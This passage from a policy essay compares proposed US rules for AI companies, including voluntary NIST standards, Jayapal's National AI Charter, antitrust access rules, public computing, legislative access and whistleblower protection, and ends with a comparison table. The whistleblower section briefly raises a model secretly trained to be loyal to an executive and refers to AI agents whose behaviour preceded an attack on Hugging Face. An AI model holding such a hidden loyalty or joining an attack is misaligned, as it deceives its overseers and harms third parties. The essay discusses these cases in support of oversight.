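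The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It says these are more flexible and that companies usually adopt them willingly, and it praises an October 2026 outline by Senator Maria Cantwell for relying on them. Voluntary standards don't require a license that officials could withhold, but they also can't stop a developer that ignores them. NIST usually writes them with companies, so newcomers need to be included in the discussions too.

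A right of appeal needs its own deadline, because a ruling can take months. Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's. The law must also specify whether a model can stay on the market during the appeal, which protects the developer, or must be withdrawn, which protects the public. One reasonable rule would limit withdrawal to a few weeks unless a judge agrees that the danger is serious.

An expiry date on an emergency order can restrain officials, because the government has to justify the order again to renew it. Expiry dates on licences can instead strengthen officials, who get a new chance to demand something in return each time a company has to ask for permission again.

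### Jayapal's National AI Charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal released the most ambitious of these designs, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The Act is a framework for legislation, and by late November she had not introduced a bill.

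Under the proposal described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, supervise all of them and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a council of state attorneys general from both parties would advise it. Every company would need approval again after ten years.

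One proposed framework would let a company own AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services, or AI systems, but not both. It would bar AI companies from running search engines or social media, and from owning businesses in fields such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. It would also ban shared executive boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals.

Each board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies would have to pay for the copyrighted work they used and recognise unions. A tax on certain uses of data would fund payments to Americans.

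Under Jayapal's bill, high-risk AI systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order a shutdown directly. A company that broke the terms could lose its charter, which Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls a corporate death penalty.

Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that these terms would end Big Tech's dominance of AI and let responsible alternatives emerge. Separation could remove some advantages that licensing leaves in place. Google would have to give up either its chips or its Gemini models, so its AI developers would have to buy computing power as their rivals do. Microsoft would presumably have to sell its stake in OpenAI.

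But the same rules could block challengers like xAI, which benefited from its ties to the social network X. Cloud companies have also financed labs that would otherwise have struggled to pay for chips.

The $1 billion threshold could make matters worse for newcomers. A start-up can reach that value in one round of funding, before it has earned anything. It would then need Congress's approval to exist, and established companies have far more experience lobbying Congress. Companies below the threshold would still need a charter, so this framework lacks the exemption that makes most current AI laws cheap for start-ups. It is unclear how many firms would need a charter, because the framework doesn't define "AI company".

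Jayapal compares the charter to a bank's, but an agency, not Congress, charters national banks today. A closer precedent is the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1816 for 20 years. When the bank sought a renewal in 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, and the bank spent heavily against his re-election. He won, and the bank lost its federal charter. An AI company facing renewal would have the same reason to spend money on elections, and a president might be able to destroy the company by vetoing its renewal.

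The framework would therefore limit corporate power largely by expanding government power. Its supporters can reply that the president would not hold all of that power. Congress would approve the largest companies, state attorneys general could enforce the rules, and states could pass stricter ones. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to accept public terms.

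Even so, the framework combines two kinds of rule that a legislature could pass separately. A rule requiring a company to separate its cloud business from its models leaves officials with little power over the company once the separation is done. Charters, renewals, release decisions and direct shutdown orders would give them power over it for as long as it existed. Thierer said of the AI Kill Switch Act that a federal shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. That may be too pessimistic, but an inspector's order should at least expire quickly unless a court confirms it.

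Three outside directors probably couldn't outvote the rest of a board, but they could learn what the company was doing and warn people outside it, if the law allowed. Much would depend on who chose the public-interest advocate, because a president who made that choice would gain an ally inside every AI company.

### Measures aimed at power itself

Antitrust enforcement can limit a company's dominance without deciding who may build AI. Besanson proposes requiring powerful suppliers to give rivals the same quality of service as their own products, disclose how their assistants choose between models, sell on non-discriminatory terms, and explain who gets restricted models and how other customers will get them. The last requirement would make it harder for suppliers to use safety as an excuse for favouring partners.

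Requiring AI companies to serve everyone equally would be dangerous if the rule covered advanced hacking or biological capabilities. The law would need a safety exception, and an auditor should check each time a company uses it. Wide access to safe capabilities has few drawbacks, and it reduces the advantage of the companies that own the best models.

Senators have proposed measures with similar aims. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office, calls for interoperable markets, in which customers can more easily combine or change suppliers. A bill from Sen. Sanders's office would create a public wealth fund and require some companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses. The fund could work against the separation, because a government that owned shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to protect them from competitors.

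Public computing would help people check the companies' claims. The June draft would have formally established the National AI Research Resource, which supplies researchers with data and computing power, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The resource could have accepted money and services from companies, which might make researchers reluctant to criticise the donors. A publicly funded laboratory with a few million dollars of computing power could find faults in existing models, but it couldn't replace a frontier developer.

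Legislators and auditors also need access to the best models, including those that companies use only internally. Otherwise, executives could get much better advice from AI than the people supervising them. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess incidents partly through members' contacts in industry. A legal right to see companies' incident records would be more reliable, because companies can ignore informal requests. Every extra user gives spies another target, so legislators should use the models on secure premises and never hold copies of them.

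Whistleblower protection is probably the cheapest safeguard. It costs newcomers almost nothing and gives officials no control over who may build AI. An employee who noticed an executive training a model to be secretly loyal to that executive could warn a regulator without losing their job. A protected route to an outside body might also have prompted an earlier investigation at OpenAI, where one team had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Companies may object that employees could leak trade secrets, but a confidential channel would limit that risk. This safeguard will become less effective if AI takes over the work of the people who might speak up.

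### The designs compared

| Design | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with size and capability | High fixed costs for newcomers | Dangerous models just below a threshold |
| Thresholds revised by a set procedure | Outdated rules, and private bargaining over whom they cover | Uncertainty for investors; delay in covering a new danger |
| Liability in place of permission | Official favouritism, delay and refusal | Weak deterrence of companies that can't pay; no prevention of irreversible harm |
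| Competing private verifiers | Political control of releases; standards that suit only the leaders | Lenient verifiers; reckless developers staying out of a voluntary scheme |
| Publicly paid assessment | Fees that burden newcomers; assessors' dependence on developers | Queues or missed tests when budgets fall |
| Silence as approval | Obstruction by delay | Release of models that nobody has examined |
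| Published criteria, appeals and expiring orders | Favouritism and political punishment | Developers doing the minimum or training for the test; slower action against a real danger |
| National AI Charter | Company control of chips, models and platforms together; release of untested high-risk systems | Political control of entry and renewal; heavy costs for small companies |
| Antitrust enforcement and access to safe capabilities | Dominance, unfair treatment of rivals and dependence on one supplier | Spread of dangerous skills, if the safety exception is too narrow |
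| Public computing for researchers | Companies' control of the evidence about their models | Dependence on corporate donors; some extra risk of theft |
| Access for legislatures and auditors | Secret leads and hidden loyalties | Theft, and misuse by the people given access |
| Whistleblower protection | Concealment by executives or officials | Leaks of sensitive information |
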